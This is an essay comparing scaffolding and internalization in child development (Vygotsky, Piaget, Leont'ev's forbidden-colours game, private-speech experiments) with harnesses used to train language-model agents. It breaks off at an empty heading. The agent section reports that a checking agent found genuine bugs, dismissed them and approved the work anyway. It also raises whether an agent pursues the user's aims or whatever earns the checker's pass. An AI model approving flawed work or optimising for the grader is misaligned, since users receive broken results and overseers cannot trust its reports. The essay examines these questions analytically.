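# Internalization of external scaffolds in human development and in AI agent training

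## What a scaffold is for a child and for a language-model agent

Scaffolding is a term from developmental psychology for help that lets a learner do something it cannot yet do alone. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the word in a study of young children who learned to build a wooden puzzle with a tutor. Software engineers now also use the word for the instructions, plans and control code they put around a language model so it can carry out long tasks. Good scaffolding may lead to internalization, in which the learner comes to do alone what it first did only with support. Does something like this happen when developers train language models? And if a learner does internalize outside structure, does that structure become harder to see and to remove?

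### A tutor and a harness

In an experiment that Wood (1986) describes, a mother sits with her four-year-old in front of 21 wooden blocks that form a stepped pyramid. Four-year-olds can't build it alone, partly because every peg fits every hole, so wrong assemblies fit together as easily as right ones. The mother knows the solution and may teach it however she likes. She can say "now you make something", name the blocks to fetch, point at them, turn a pair so that the peg faces the hole, or join the pair herself while the child watches. Wood ranks these as five levels of control, from least to most. Help is contingent when the mother moves to a higher level right after a failure and to a lower one after a success. Fading is the gradual withdrawal of help as the child improves.

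Some of the mother's help has little to do with how the blocks fit together. Wood (2021), in *The Why?*, recalls mothers who hid a block under a hand because the child would otherwise fixate on it and forget the rest. The mother also knows from the start that, at the end of the session, the experimenter will take the pyramid apart and ask the child to build it alone.

The second case comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. An engineer there used a one-sentence prompt to ask for an application for making retro video games. Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded, first worked on it as a single agent. The result looked plausible, but the characters did not respond when the engineer pressed play. The engineer also ran the model in a program that divided the work among three agents, at over twenty times the cost. A planner expanded the sentence into a specification of 16 features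 spread over ten stages, and a second agent built the features one at a time. A third clicked through the running application, scored it against criteria it had agreed with the builder before each stage, and sent the work back if any score fell below a threshold. The resulting game roughly worked. AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, describes an earlier version in which the agent began each new session by reading a progress file, and a stored list of features recorded whether each one passed its tests.

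The hand over the block and the one-feature-at-a-time rule both give the learner less to attend to and keep it on task, without teaching it anything about pegs or databases. But the child changes while building, whereas the model's weights are the same at the end of a run as at the start. An agent can work inside such a program a thousand times and internalize nothing unless someone then trains the model on those runs.

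### Terms on the model's side

A model's behaviour depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training changes and that stay fixed while people use it. The context is the text the model can read while it works, including instructions, hints, tool results and its own earlier steps. On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. A harness is a program that runs the model in a loop, supplies tools and memory, and determines when to stop. The model and the harness together make an agent. A trajectory is the ordered record of what an agent saw, wrote and did in one attempt.

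Writers on AI agents use "scaffold" and "harness" inconsistently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary prompted by this confusion, uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (its instructions, tool descriptions and memory) and "harness" for the loop that executes its actions. It also notes that for some products "harness" means everything except the model. A wider definition is more useful for comparing agents with children. In this wider sense, a scaffold is any outside support that lets a learner or agent do what it cannot yet do alone, whether or not anyone means to remove it. This includes both an agent's harness and a mother's pointing finger.

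Pea (2004) would reject that wider sense. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, he argues that fading is part of what scaffolding means, and that support which never fades is "distributed intelligence", an ability that people and their tools have jointly. He adds that support cannot fade in some computer-supported activities, because nobody could do them without the computer. By his standard, a permanent agent harness is not a scaffold. His distinction matters even for someone who uses the word more loosely, and the term "offloading" captures much of it. Offloading means using an outside aid in place of one's own memory or reasoning while the aid is still present, and a learner who does this may perform very well without learning anything.

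Training is how something in the context could end up in the weights. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on chosen examples, such as trajectories in which an agent succeeded with a harness, so that the model becomes more likely to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, a scoring rule gives each trajectory a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In context distillation, the teacher has a prompt in its context that the student lacks, though the two can otherwise be the same model. If the training works, the student behaves as if it had the prompt too.

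Internalization, for a child or a model, is then a change after which the learner no longer needs the scaffold to do what it first did only with it. This defines internalization by behaviour. Success without the scaffold doesn't show whether the child silently repeats the mother's instructions, or whether the model's weights contain anything that resembles the checklist.

### Three claims that can come apart

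The worry that structure supplied from outside moves into an agent and disappears from view contains three claims. The migration claim is that the structure moves into the agent at all. The inspectability claim is that people find it harder to see once it has moved, and the removability claim is that they find it harder to remove.

Any of these could hold without the next. An agent that learned to plan from a harness might still write its plan at the top of every trajectory, where anyone can read it. A habit that nobody can locate in the weights might still disappear after a little more fine-tuning. If migration fails, the other two don't arise.

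"Harder to see" also needs a baseline. A person can read all the text and code in a harness and still be unable to predict its effects. Anthropic's engineer put the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" into the grading criteria for web pages and found that it pushed the designs toward one particular look, which the engineer hadn't fully anticipated. When the engineer later cut the harness back drastically, the results got worse and it was difficult to tell which parts had mattered. The inspectability claim therefore has to be that trained-in order is even harder to inspect than a harness. There is an obvious reason to expect this, since a list of weights contains no sentences to read.

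As for removal, Hugging Face points out that a developer who gets the context wrong in a deployed agent can change the prompt and redeploy, while one who gets it wrong during training has to retrain. This compares the effort of the two fixes and leaves open whether retraining removes the unwanted behaviour completely. The removability claim is also about taking away what the learner absorbed, whereas a tutor wants to take away the support and keep the performance.

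### Withdrawing the scaffold and giving it back

The withdrawal test removes the scaffold and measures what the learner does alone. *B* is the learner's success rate alone before training, *S* is its rate with the scaffold before training, and *A* is its rate alone after training. If *S* is higher than *B*, the scaffold helped. If *A* is also higher than *B*, the learner has improved even without the scaffold, and (*A* − *B*) / (*S* − *B*) is that gain as a fraction of the scaffold's help. For example, if an agent completed 30 of 100 tasks alone and 70 with a checklist, then completed 60 without the checklist after training, its gain would be 30 tasks, or three quarters of the 40 that the checklist had added.

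The agent might have improved just as much from practice, so the result doesn't show that it internalized three quarters of the checklist. Wood tells of a six-year-old boy who counted a ten-pence coin as one penny until a girl his age showed him how to count on from ten. The next day he did a variety of such tasks alone. This is a withdrawal test of a sort, but the researchers had deliberately picked children who were about to discover the idea. To credit the girl with his improvement, one would need to compare him with similar boys who spent the same time with the coins but got no help. For a model, the equivalent comparison is with a second copy that receives the same amount of training on the same tasks without any material from the scaffold.

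Internalization also requires the same learner to work first with the scaffold and then without it. Anthropic's engineer eventually removed the division into stages, and the agent still worked, but by then a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had replaced the old one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* states the general principle that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these become outdated as models improve. The principle is good engineering advice but weak evidence of internalization, because it would hold whether a model had absorbed the routine or had simply become better at long tasks.

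Passing a test without the scaffold doesn't show how the learner did it. Wood and Wood (1999), in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, taught 14- and 15-year-olds to expand (*x* + *n*)² with a computer tutor, and tested them on paper after each session and again about four weeks later. The delay matters because a gain that lasts ten minutes isn't much of a change in the learner. The researchers acknowledged that a pupil might just memorize the pattern *x*² + 2*nx* + *n*², but reasoned that test scores would then be unrelated to what the pupil knew beforehand or how the pupil had worked with the tutor. Scores rose with prior knowledge, which by that reasoning counts against pure memorizing. To see whether the learning generalized, they also looked at related problems such as (*x* − *n*)² and (*x* + *n*)³. Pea gives a blunter warning with the example of Clever Hans, a horse that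 seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner, who thought the horse was working alone. An experimenter who deletes an agent's instructions but leaves its old progress file in the working folder makes the same mistake.

The reintroduction test gives the scaffold back to a learner that has learned to do without it and measures the new success rate, *R*. If *R* is higher than *A*, the scaffold still supplies something the learner lacks. If *R* is lower, the scaffold now interferes, perhaps because it clashes with the learner's own procedure. If the two are equal, the scaffold may have nothing left to add, as would be expected after complete migration. But the learner may also have stopped paying attention to such help, or the tasks may be so easy that nothing could raise the score. Neither test directly measures inspectability or removability. To assess those, researchers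 have to look for the trained-in behaviour and try to undo it.

### Skills, self-regulation and goals

A learner might internalize several different kinds of things from a scaffold. *Apprenticeship in Thinking*, a 1990 book by the psychologist Barbara Rogoff, lists six things that a tutor does, and *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* reproduces the list. Some teach a skill, such as demonstrating an idealized version of the act and marking the difference between what the child made and the ideal solution. Others keep the child going, such as maintaining the pursuit of the goal and controlling frustration. The first item on the list is recruiting the child's interest in the task "as it is defined by the tutor", so the goal initially belongs to the tutor.

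A child might leave the session able to fit the blocks together. Or she might have learned to keep herself on task, for example by looking for the next biggest block and leaving the tempting one alone when no hand covers it. Or she might have come to care whether the pyramid gets built. The test at the end of the session mostly measures the skill, with some self-regulation mixed in. It is weak evidence of whether building the pyramid has become her own goal, because an adult has just asked her to build one. Testing that would require leaving her in a room with the blocks and other toys and asking for nothing.

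Agents show the same gap between skill and self-regulation. In early runs of Anthropic's harness, the agent that checked the work found genuine faults, convinced itself that they didn't matter, and approved the work anyway. It could spot a bug but had no procedure for holding to a standard afterward, so the engineer supplied one from outside over several rounds of changes to the prompt. If a developer then trained this strictness into the weights and the agent passed a withdrawal test, that would be evidence of an internalized procedure. But it wouldn't show whether the agent pursues what the user wants or whatever earns a pass from the checker. To find out, the developer would have to construct situations in which the two diverge.

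Coherence, or acting consistently toward the same ends across time and situations, tends to obscure this distinction. Anthropic reports that models lose coherence on lengthy tasks as the context fills up, and a harness can greatly reduce this problem. But the coherence then belongs to the model and harness together, and it lasts for one job. An agent could keep to its plan for six hours and bring no lasting aim of its own to the next job. Having an aim doesn't imply ability either, since a child may badly want to build the pyramid and still be unable to.

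No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Vygotsky's theory of development offers an account of how outside support becomes inner ability, but that account still needs testing. Studies of children and adults can follow a learner for weeks after the help or enforcement ends, but they can't compare a child with an identical copy raised without the tutor. Researchers can make that comparison with models, though the easiest thing to measure is success on tasks, which is mainly evidence of skill. Experiments that plant a behaviour in a model and then try to find or remove it test inspectability and removability directly, though the experimenters know what they planted. Developers' reports cover agents doing real work, where the model and the harness often change at the same time. A result about children applies to models only if the two kinds of learning are alike in the relevant respect,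 which has to be argued separately.

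## Vygotsky's theory of internalization and the objections to it

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934) proposed that children's deliberate memory, attention and reasoning begin as things they do with other people. People who claim that outside support can become inner ability usually start from his account, and a few AI researchers have borrowed it too. But he published little data to support it, and later psychologists have disputed whether anything moves "inward" at all.

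### First between people, then within the child

Vygotsky (1931), in *Genesis of Higher Mental Functions*, stated the idea as a law: "every function in the cultural development of the child appears on the stage twice", first between people and then within the child. He called it a genetic law, using "genetic" to mean developmental. It covers voluntary attention, logical memory, the formation of concepts and the will. He credited its core idea to the French psychologist Pierre Janet, who held that children come to apply to themselves the forms of behaviour that others first applied to them.

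Vygotsky used arguing as an example. Drawing on studies by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, he held that children first argue with each other, and that a child who later weighs reasons alone is having an argument with herself. Psychologists had assumed the opposite order, in which each child can already reason and an argument starts when two children's reasoning conflicts. Vygotsky saw the same move from shared to individual activity in the history of work, where one person gave the orders and another carried them out until a single person did both. In this theory, "external" means social, in that two people once shared the process.

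They share it largely through signs. A sign is anything people use to direct behaviour, such as a word or a knot tied as a reminder. In *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions* (1978), Vygotsky compared signs with tools and distinguished them by what they affect. A tool changes an object, while a sign influences a person, as when a knot reminds someone of an errand without changing the errand. Vygotsky called acting through a tool or sign "mediation", and he reserved "higher psychological function" for activity that combines the two.

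That definition makes the law a weaker claim than it sounds, because signs are social products and so any function that counts as higher has a social ingredient from the start. If a child developed some kind of memory alone, Vygotsky could assign it to what he called the natural line of development. He had already divided memory this way in a 1929 article, which said that an older child remembers more than a younger one partly because her memory has matured and partly because she has learned better methods. On a stronger reading, all cognitive abilities begin as social exchanges. *Lev Semyonovich Vygotsky (1896--1934)* (2004), an otherwise sympathetic note, dismisses this as very unconvincing. The testable part of the theory is narrower and concerns the order in which abilities appear and how they change as they are internalized.

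Vygotsky's favourite illustration is pointing. An infant reaches for an object too far away, and his hand stays in the air with the fingers still grasping. He is only trying to get hold of the object, but the movement also happens to indicate it. His mother takes the movement to mean that he wants the object and comes to help. The movement has a meaning for her before it has one for him, and Vygotsky remarked that the child is the last person to recognize his own gesture. Eventually the child connects the movement with the whole situation and starts to make it for her. Since it no longer has to grasp anything, the movement shrinks to a simple gesture.

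The mother in this story never points, so the child isn't imitating her. He adopts the meaning that his own movement had for her. Vygotsky gives no ages or counts and describes no particular child, so it is better to treat the story as an explanation of his idea than as evidence for it.

Vygotsky used "internalization" to mean "the internal reconstruction of an external operation". He argued that the external form persists and keeps changing for a long time before it turns inward, and that the resulting function follows different laws. For many functions, he added, the stage of external signs lasts forever. A very young child remembers without aids, an older one relies on reminders, and a still older one seems to remember directly again. Vygotsky considered this return an illusion, because the oldest child now uses signs internally. A withdrawal test therefore can't establish internalization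 in his sense, since the youngest and oldest children both remember without external aids.

### From conversation to inner speech

Vygotsky developed his account of internalization most fully for speech. Young children often talk aloud as they play without seeming to care whether anyone follows. Piaget named this "egocentric speech" in the 1920s. According to Vygotsky's summary, Piaget thought it reflected the child's self-centred thinking, did not help with the activity it accompanied, and disappeared as the child became more social.

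In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), Vygotsky proposed the opposite order of development, in which speech starts as communication. Part of it then becomes speech for oneself, still audible, which the child uses to think and to get past difficulties. Later it becomes silent inner speech. According to *Mind in Society* (1978), the timing of self-directed speech also changes. At first it accompanies or follows the child's actions, and later it precedes and guides them, much as young children name a drawing after finishing it and older ones name it beforehand. Vygotsky's colleague R. E. Levina recorded a girl of four and a half who said that she could use the stick, and then used it to knock down a piece of candy.

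Vygotsky disagreed with several psychologists of his time who thought inner speech was ordinary speech without sound. He thought it was a different kind of speech, because the speaker is also the listener and already knows the topic. In one of his examples, someone notices that a clock has stopped and asks why. The answer is "the clock fell", and "fell" is the news. If someone instead hears a crash and asks what fell, the answer is the same, but "the clock" is the news. Vygotsky called the news the psychological predicate, whatever its grammatical role. Even in conversation, people who share a situation can drop everything else. Passengers watching for the same tram need only say "coming". He claimed that this shortening is the rule in inner speech, leaving a series of predicates that would baffle an outsider.

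This claim led Vygotsky to a different prediction from Piaget's. Both agreed that self-directed speech becomes rarer and has more or less gone by school age. If it disappears because children outgrow their egocentrism, as Piaget held, the last of it should sound much like normal conversation. But Vygotsky reported that children's self-directed speech barely differed from their social speech at three, while at seven it differed in nearly every respect and had become harder for others to understand. He concluded that children continue to talk to themselves but gradually stop doing so aloud.

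The comparison is well designed, but it would be more persuasive if Vygotsky had reported the counts. The difference between self-directed and social speech would also grow if children simply got better at talking to other people, so the comparison doesn't establish that self-directed speech itself became more clipped. Later experiments on self-directed speech are a better guide than Vygotsky's own report.

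If Vygotsky was right, though, a structure may be hard for other people to recognize after a learner has absorbed it. A child's speech to herself becomes hard to follow while it is still audible, before it becomes inner speech. So even a perfect recording of a seven-year-old's inner speech would not reproduce what her mother used to tell her word for word.

### The zone of proximal development

Vygotsky's best-known term, the zone of proximal development, comes from a discussion of mental testing. Suppose that two ten-year-olds both solve problems alone at the level of a typical eight-year-old. An ordinary test would place them at the same level. The examiner then helps by asking leading questions, demonstrating a solution, or starting one and letting the child finish. With this help, one child solves problems up to the twelve-year-old level and the other only up to the nine-year-old level.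 Vygotsky defined the zone as the distance between the level a child reaches alone and the level she reaches "under adult guidance or in collaboration with more capable peers". The zone is four years for the first child and one year for the second. He called the abilities a child already has alone the "fruits" of development and those in the zone its "buds".

The zone resembles *S* − *B*, the amount by which help raises a learner's success, but Vygotsky meant it to predict development. He wrote that a child will be able to do by herself tomorrow what she can do with assistance today. His evidence was a study by the American researcher Dorothea McCarthy, in which five-to-seven-year-olds did alone what three-to-five-year-olds could do only under guidance or in groups. That result fits his claim, but it fits equally well with the view that children improve as they get older, with or without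 guidance, because the comparison includes no children who did not receive guidance.

Vygotsky never used the word "scaffolding", which dates from four decades after his death, and his idea was somewhat different. In scaffolding, a tutor helps a child learn a particular task, such as building a wooden pyramid. Vygotsky was interested in the broader functions that lessons begin to develop, and he thought that when a child first masters an operation such as addition, the underlying development has only just begun. He also thought that help had limits. A child who is stuck on an arithmetic problem may grasp the solution at once when the teacher writes it on the blackboard, but she would not understand higher mathematics however many times it was demonstrated.

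### Galperin's stages

Pyotr Galperin, who worked with Vygotsky's former students in Kharkiv and developed his own theory from the 1950s on, gave the most explicit account of what a teacher should do to help a learner internalize an ability. In his scheme, the learner first gets an orientation to the task, often written on a card, that covers the goal and which features of the material matter. She then carries out the action with real objects, or with a model or diagram of them. Next she talks through the action aloud without the objects, so that another person can still check each step. After that she talks herself through it silently, and eventually the silent words drop away too and she is aware of little but the result.

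A child learning to add three and two first pushes two piles of counters together and counts them all. Later she describes the steps aloud without the counters, and later still she does them in her head. Along the way she stops counting the first pile and counts on from three. Galperin treated this shortening as separate from the move inward, and distinguished both from how widely the learner can apply the action and how fluently she performs it. He thought attention could form in the same way, as an act of checking that has become silent, abbreviated and automatic.

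Galperin's scheme can be tested. If it is right, pupils who skip the spoken stage, for example, should end up with a skill that is less flexible or more dependent on the objects. But a successful test would show only that teachers can build a mental action in this order, and children may acquire most of their mental actions in some other way. Galperin also changed the starting point from an exchange with another person, as in Vygotsky's theory, to handling objects under a teacher's supervision.

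### Piaget's reply

Piaget did not see Vygotsky's book until twenty-five years after its publication, and the two men never met. In *Comments on Vygotsky's critical remarks*, Piaget (1962) agreed completely that egocentric speech is the starting point of inner speech. He also conceded that the amount of egocentric speech varies too much with circumstances to be the measure of egocentrism he had once hoped for.

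Piaget kept the concept of egocentrism, by which he meant a failure to distinguish one's own point of view from other people's. A new lecturer who talks over his students' heads has this problem, even though he is addressing an audience. Vygotsky had described self-directed and communicative speech as equally social, but Piaget answered that being in contact with someone is not the same as cooperating with them. He had found that children under about seven who play marbles together don't coordinate the rules, so each plays his own game and everybody wins. This is a problem for a theory of internalization, because a young child who can't yet take in her partner's point of view may be unable to absorb much of what the partner contributes.

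Piaget argued that a child does not learn how classes nest inside each other just by learning the words and the rule that all roses are flowers. He reported that children can say that all roses are flowers, and that not all flowers are roses, and still fail to conclude that there are more flowers than roses. To reach that conclusion, the child has to construct a small system for herself. If *A* is the roses, *A*′ the other flowers and *B* all the flowers, she must grasp that *A* + *A*′ = *B* and also be able to reverse this, as *A* = *B* − *A*′. Only then can she infer that *A* is smaller than *B*. In Piaget's view, teaching helps when it extends something the child has already begun to build, and can hold her back when it comes too early or too late.

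Vygotsky's limit on imitation partly answers this objection, since he too thought that children benefit only from help within their reach. The two still disagree about origins. Piaget held that the operations a person performs alone and those people perform together are identical, which suggests that neither has to come first. Readers once thought Vygotsky had "smashed to pieces" Piaget's early work, but Obukhova (2016) reports that nobody thinks so today. According to an editor's note to Vygotsky's *The Problem of Speech and Thinking in Piaget’s Theory*, the criticism hardly applies to Piaget's later work.

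### Does anything cross a boundary?

More radical critics rejected the division between inside and outside. Barbara Rogoff argued in the 1990s that people change by taking part in shared activities, and that nothing has to move from the activity into the person. In one of her cases, Girl Scouts selling cookies learn to track orders and money together with customers and parents, using printed forms, and each girl comes to the next sale changed by having taken part in the last one. Rogoff called this participatory appropriation. Eugene Matusov went further in a 1998 paper, *When Solo Activity Is Not Privileged*. He argued that psychologists who talk of internalization treat working alone as the true measure of development, when it is just one more way of taking part in social life. A child who builds a pyramid alone for an experimenter is still doing what an adult asked, with blocks that an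 adult made.

Jeanette Lawrence and Jaan Valsiner had already defended the concept in 1993 by separating two meanings of it. They gave up the first, transmission, in which the child receives content from society. They kept the second, transformation, in which the child takes apart what others offer and builds something of her own that may differ from it considerably. Both meanings have some support in Vygotsky. Within a few paragraphs of the 1931 text, he wrote that the mechanism behind the higher functions "is a copy from the social" and that the move inward changes the structure of the process.

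The critics seem to be right to object to the metaphor of the mind as a container, which a good deal of loose writing about internalization does use. But the phenomenon is real even if the metaphor is wrong. The child could not build the pyramid before the session and can build it afterward with the same blocks, so something about her has changed, and psychologists need a word for changes of this kind. Matusov's point about working alone is still useful in practice as a warning about leftover supports, like the cues that Clever Hans picked up.

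James Wertsch also found the word "internalization" misleading, mainly because many skills never become internal. In *Mind as Action* (1998) he replaced it with two terms: mastery, which is knowing how to use a cultural tool, and appropriation, which is making that tool one's own. One of his examples is Estonians who grew up under Soviet rule, many of whom could recite the official history of how their country joined the Soviet Union but didn't believe it. They had mastered the account and would have passed a withdrawal test, which checks whether someone can still perform without the scaffold, but they resisted appropriating it.

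Some skills may always depend on external structure. The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how teams fix a ship's position on US Navy vessels. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he described much of the calculation as happening in the instruments, the chart and the talk between crew members. An expert's skill is largely in working with these things, and she could not do the job without them. The philosopher Andy Clark used long multiplication to make a similar case in *Being There* (1997). Most people learn a few small steps and keep the rest on paper. On this view, the brain does not need to reproduce a structure that is reliably available in the world.

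Vygotsky said that many functions keep their external signs forever, but he gave no rule for predicting which ones. A skill that survives the loss of its aid therefore confirms the theory, while a skill that collapses doesn't count against it. He admitted that psychologists knew only the "barest outline" of internalization.

### The condition of the texts

The published texts are also an imperfect guide to exactly what Vygotsky claimed. *Mind in Society* was compiled from several manuscripts, and its editors cut repetition and added material from elsewhere to clarify his points. Two of them, Michael Cole and Sylvia Scribner, acknowledge in its introduction that he presents almost no raw data, and that most of the studies he mentions were pilots that his students never prepared for publication. In his defence, they say that he ran experiments to make the process of solving a problem visible,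 and cared less about the score. *Thinking and Speech* is a loosely connected set of pieces from different years. One widely read English version, Vygotsky's *Thinking and Speaking* (1934), combines the work of different translators. The English and Russian versions of *Tool and Symbol in Child Development*, by Vygotsky and Luria (1930), differ, and later editors have altered the English in places to match the Russian. *Vygotsky's natural history of signs*, an article on his theory of signs, raises the question of how far his works form a consistent whole.

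These problems affect the pointing story. In *Mind in Society* the child's movement becomes a "true gesture", whereas in the 1931 text it becomes a "gesture for oneself". The latter is the last step of a sequence that Vygotsky took from the philosopher Hegel, in which something exists first in itself, then for others and then for itself. A reader of *Mind in Society* could easily miss that the final step is about the child's relation to himself. Piaget's reply has a related weakness, because he had seen only one chapter and some excerpts, and said he did not know the rest of the work.

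### What the theory predicts that its rivals don't

A psychologist who thinks that children improve through practice and maturation alone can also explain why a child who needed help at four doesn't need it at six. The example of the two ten-year-olds doesn't distinguish this view from Vygotsky's either, since the child who gains more from help may later learn faster simply because she is a quicker learner.

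A sharper prediction is that if a child reconstructs her exchange with her tutor, the details of that exchange should show in her later solo work. Suppose one tutor teaches the pyramid by asking "which is the next biggest?" and another by saying where each block goes, and both groups of children do equally well. On Vygotsky's account, the two groups should approach the task differently when alone and have trouble with different variations of it. If practice alone explained their learning, equal amounts of practice would give no reason to expect these differences.

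Those traces should also have changed form. Vygotsky's reconstruction implies a shorter process with a different organization, whereas children who had stored a copy of the tutor's instructions would probably go through the same steps silently and take about as long. Reconstruction may also make improvement uneven. *The genesis of higher mental functions*, a commentary on his work, notes that when children take up a new system of signs, their performance may drop for a while before rising well above the old level. Plain accumulation of skill would not produce this dip, but other theories in which learners switch methods would also predict it.

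Vygotsky's theory predicts that children should manage a given kind of reasoning with a partner before they manage it alone. Piaget held that the same operations underlie both, which implies that they should appear in both settings at about the same time. Vygotsky's theory also predicts that talking to themselves helps children solve problems. Keeping a child quiet should therefore hurt her performance, especially on the problems she finds hardest, whereas it should have no effect if self-directed speech merely accompanies what she is doing, as Piaget first thought. Levina found that attempts to stop children from talking during a difficult task either failed or made them freeze up.

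## Studies of inner speech, memory cards and the mental abacus

Levina's attempts to keep children quiet were an early form of a method psychologists still use, in which they interfere with a suspected inner aid and see whether the learner performs worse. One of the earliest experiments in this area instead offered people an aid and recorded who could use it.

### The forbidden-colours game

Vygotsky's colleague Aleksei Leont'ev, in *The development of voluntary attention in the child* (1932), turned an old children's game into a test of attention. The experimenter asked 18 questions, seven of them about colours, and the player had to answer promptly. To win a prize, the player could not name either of two forbidden colours or repeat any colour. Some questions, such as "what colour are tomatoes?" when red was forbidden, invited mistakes. After one round, the experimenter laid out nine coloured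 cards, said they would help, and asked a similar set of questions with two new forbidden colours.

Once a player sets aside the two forbidden colours, seven cards remain, one for each colour question. If she turns over a card each time she names its colour, she can always see which colours she may still name and doesn't have to remember them. This is offloading, because the cards stay on the table throughout.

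A 13-year-old called Nastya made four mistakes without the cards: she said "grey" three times and named both forbidden colours. With the cards she made one, on a question she answered before looking at them. She also said that tomatoes were green and flags were black. Leont'ev noticed that younger schoolchildren sometimes followed the cards so strictly that they gave answers that fit every rule but made no sense.

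Children below school age mostly couldn't use the cards. A five-year-old became attached to the white card and answered "white" to three different questions. Afterwards he guessed that he had won, although he could recite both rules. When the experimenter asked another child how the cards might help him more, he suggested making a house with them. After several more hints he found the method and made no mistakes in the next round.

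Leont'ev tested 30 people. The last column below is calculated from his averages.

| Age | Players | Mistakes without cards (out of 7) | Mistakes with cards | Share of mistakes the cards removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 7 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 8% |
| 8–9 | 7 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 55% |
| 10–13 | 8 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 90% |
| 22–27 | 8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 57% |

The number of mistakes that the cards prevented rose from 0.3 in the youngest group to 2.8 in the older schoolchildren, then fell to 0.8 in adults. Leont'ev inferred that adults do well without cards because the outer sign has become an inner one, a process he called "ingrowing". As further evidence, he noted that some adults laid out only the forbidden colours and kept track of the others in their heads. Others looked at the whole row without touching it, and one woman explained that she could see which colours she was still allowed to mention. Leont'ev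 thought she was marking the used cards mentally. He compared the change to the way a lecturer's notes shrink over the years from a thick sheaf to a few words that the lecturer hardly looks at.

René van der Veer returned to the game in a 1994 chapter, *The forbidden colors game: An argument in favor of internalization?* Michael Cole describes the chapter as a replication in a 2004 mailing-list message. The title's question is reasonable even on Leont'ev's own numbers. Adults have better memories than children and more practice at stopping themselves from saying things, and either would reduce their mistakes even if they had not internalized the cards. The gap between results with and without cards also narrowed partly because adults had fewer mistakes left to prevent. The cards reduced adults' mistakes by about the same proportion as those of the eight- and nine-year-olds. Adults without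 cards also did clearly worse than older schoolchildren with them, so any internal aid the adults used was less effective than the cards.

The design adds to the doubt because the round with cards always came second, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Players who did not work out how to use the cards got an explanation and an extra round, and Leont'ev generally used that round in his averages. He conceded that 30 people were too few for exact figures. But the five- and six-year-olds hardly improved despite the practice, which suggests that practice alone didn't do much, at least at that age.

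The biggest gap is that Leont'ev never ran a withdrawal test, in which the schoolchildren would have played a final round without the cards. He compared people of different ages instead. As far as his report indicates, the adults had never played with coloured cards as children, so if they had internalized anything, it was a more general habit of using signs. His experiment couldn't establish what that habit consisted of or whether it was made of words.

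### Children who talk to themselves

Speech is easier to study than an imaginary card because part of it is audible for some years. Psychologists now usually call that part "private speech" instead of "egocentric speech". Older children and adults who still use it tend to mutter or whisper, as expected from Vygotsky's account. A widely used coding scheme by the psychologist Laura Berk separates private speech into three categories: remarks unrelated to the task; remarks about the task spoken aloud; and muttering, whispering or silent lip movements.

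How much children talk to themselves also depends on how hard the task is. Vygotsky reported that they did so more as a task became harder, and that they started immediately when the experimenter left the room or ignored their appeals for help. Later researchers have sometimes found a steady rise with difficulty and sometimes a curved relationship, so a study that ignores difficulty can easily miss a link between talking and success.

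Adam Winsler and colleagues found in 1997 that preschoolers were more likely to solve a problem after an adult's guidance if they talked to themselves than if they stayed silent. The talk may have helped, or children who were already succeeding may have had more to say. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter has to prevent the talk, including silent inner speech, without stopping the child from working on the problem.

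Researchers usually block inner speech by having people repeat a word aloud over and over. This occupies the speech system and makes it hard to say anything else, even silently. But doing any two things at once is hard, so a good experiment compares the repetition with a task that involves no words, such as tapping a foot at the same speed.

Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough, in *The Roles of Private Speech and Inner Speech in Planning* (2010), made this comparison using the Tower of London puzzle. Three coloured disks sit on three pegs that hold one, two and three disks. The player moves one disk at a time to turn one arrangement into another in as few moves as possible. In the first experiment, 30 children with an average age of nine solved puzzles of two to five moves. They said "Monday" once a second in one condition and tapped a foot once a second in the other.

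Saying "Monday" made no difference to how many puzzles the children solved. Lidstone and colleagues concluded that the children had hardly planned at all, so the result does not show that the prediction was wrong. The children made their first move after about three seconds on average, whether the puzzle needed two moves or five, and in the tapping condition they talked to themselves on only 7% of the puzzles.

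So the researchers ran a second experiment that required 30 new children to plan. Each child worked out the solution mentally and said how many moves it would take before moving any disks. The children said "Monday" or tapped only while planning. This time they solved fewer puzzles when they had said "Monday" than when they had tapped (*F*(1, 29) = 10.55, *p* = .003). The average drop works out to about 0.6 standard deviations of the children's individual drops, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. When they were free to speak, the children talked to themselves on 47% of the puzzles, ranging from 34% of the two-move puzzles to 60% of the five-move ones, though the harder puzzles also gave them more time to talk.

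The two experiments together are more persuasive than the second alone. The side tasks differed in their effects only when children planned, and this difference between the experiments was statistically significant (*p* = .02). If saying "Monday" were just more tiring than tapping, it should have hurt performance more than tapping did in both experiments.

The children slipped up more often at saying "Monday" than at tapping, on about 20% of puzzles against 9% in the second experiment. This suggests that saying the word was more demanding, which leaves some doubt about the result. The second experiment also required children to hold a whole plan in memory, so saying "Monday" may have stopped them from rehearsing a plan they had made without words. The researchers reply that planning without memory would be of little use. That seems right about planning in general, but it leaves open whether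 inner speech helped the children make the plan or remember it.

To tie the loss more closely to speech, the researchers checked whether children who talked to themselves more when free to speak also lost more when they couldn't. They had predicted this for puzzles of intermediate difficulty. The correlation was .47 for four-move puzzles (*p* = .01) and close to zero for two- and three-move puzzles. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it is one significant result out of four and each child attempted only two four-move puzzles per condition. Three-move puzzles might also have counted as intermediate.

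A child's general command of language may matter less than one would expect. In *Verbal mediation of cognition in children with Specific Language Impairment*, Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough gave the same kind of puzzle to 21 children aged 7 to 11 with weak language but normal nonverbal ability, and to 21 matched children without language problems. They found no difference between the groups in susceptibility to the interference, but with samples this small, only a large difference would have been easy to detect.

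### Adults without an inner voice

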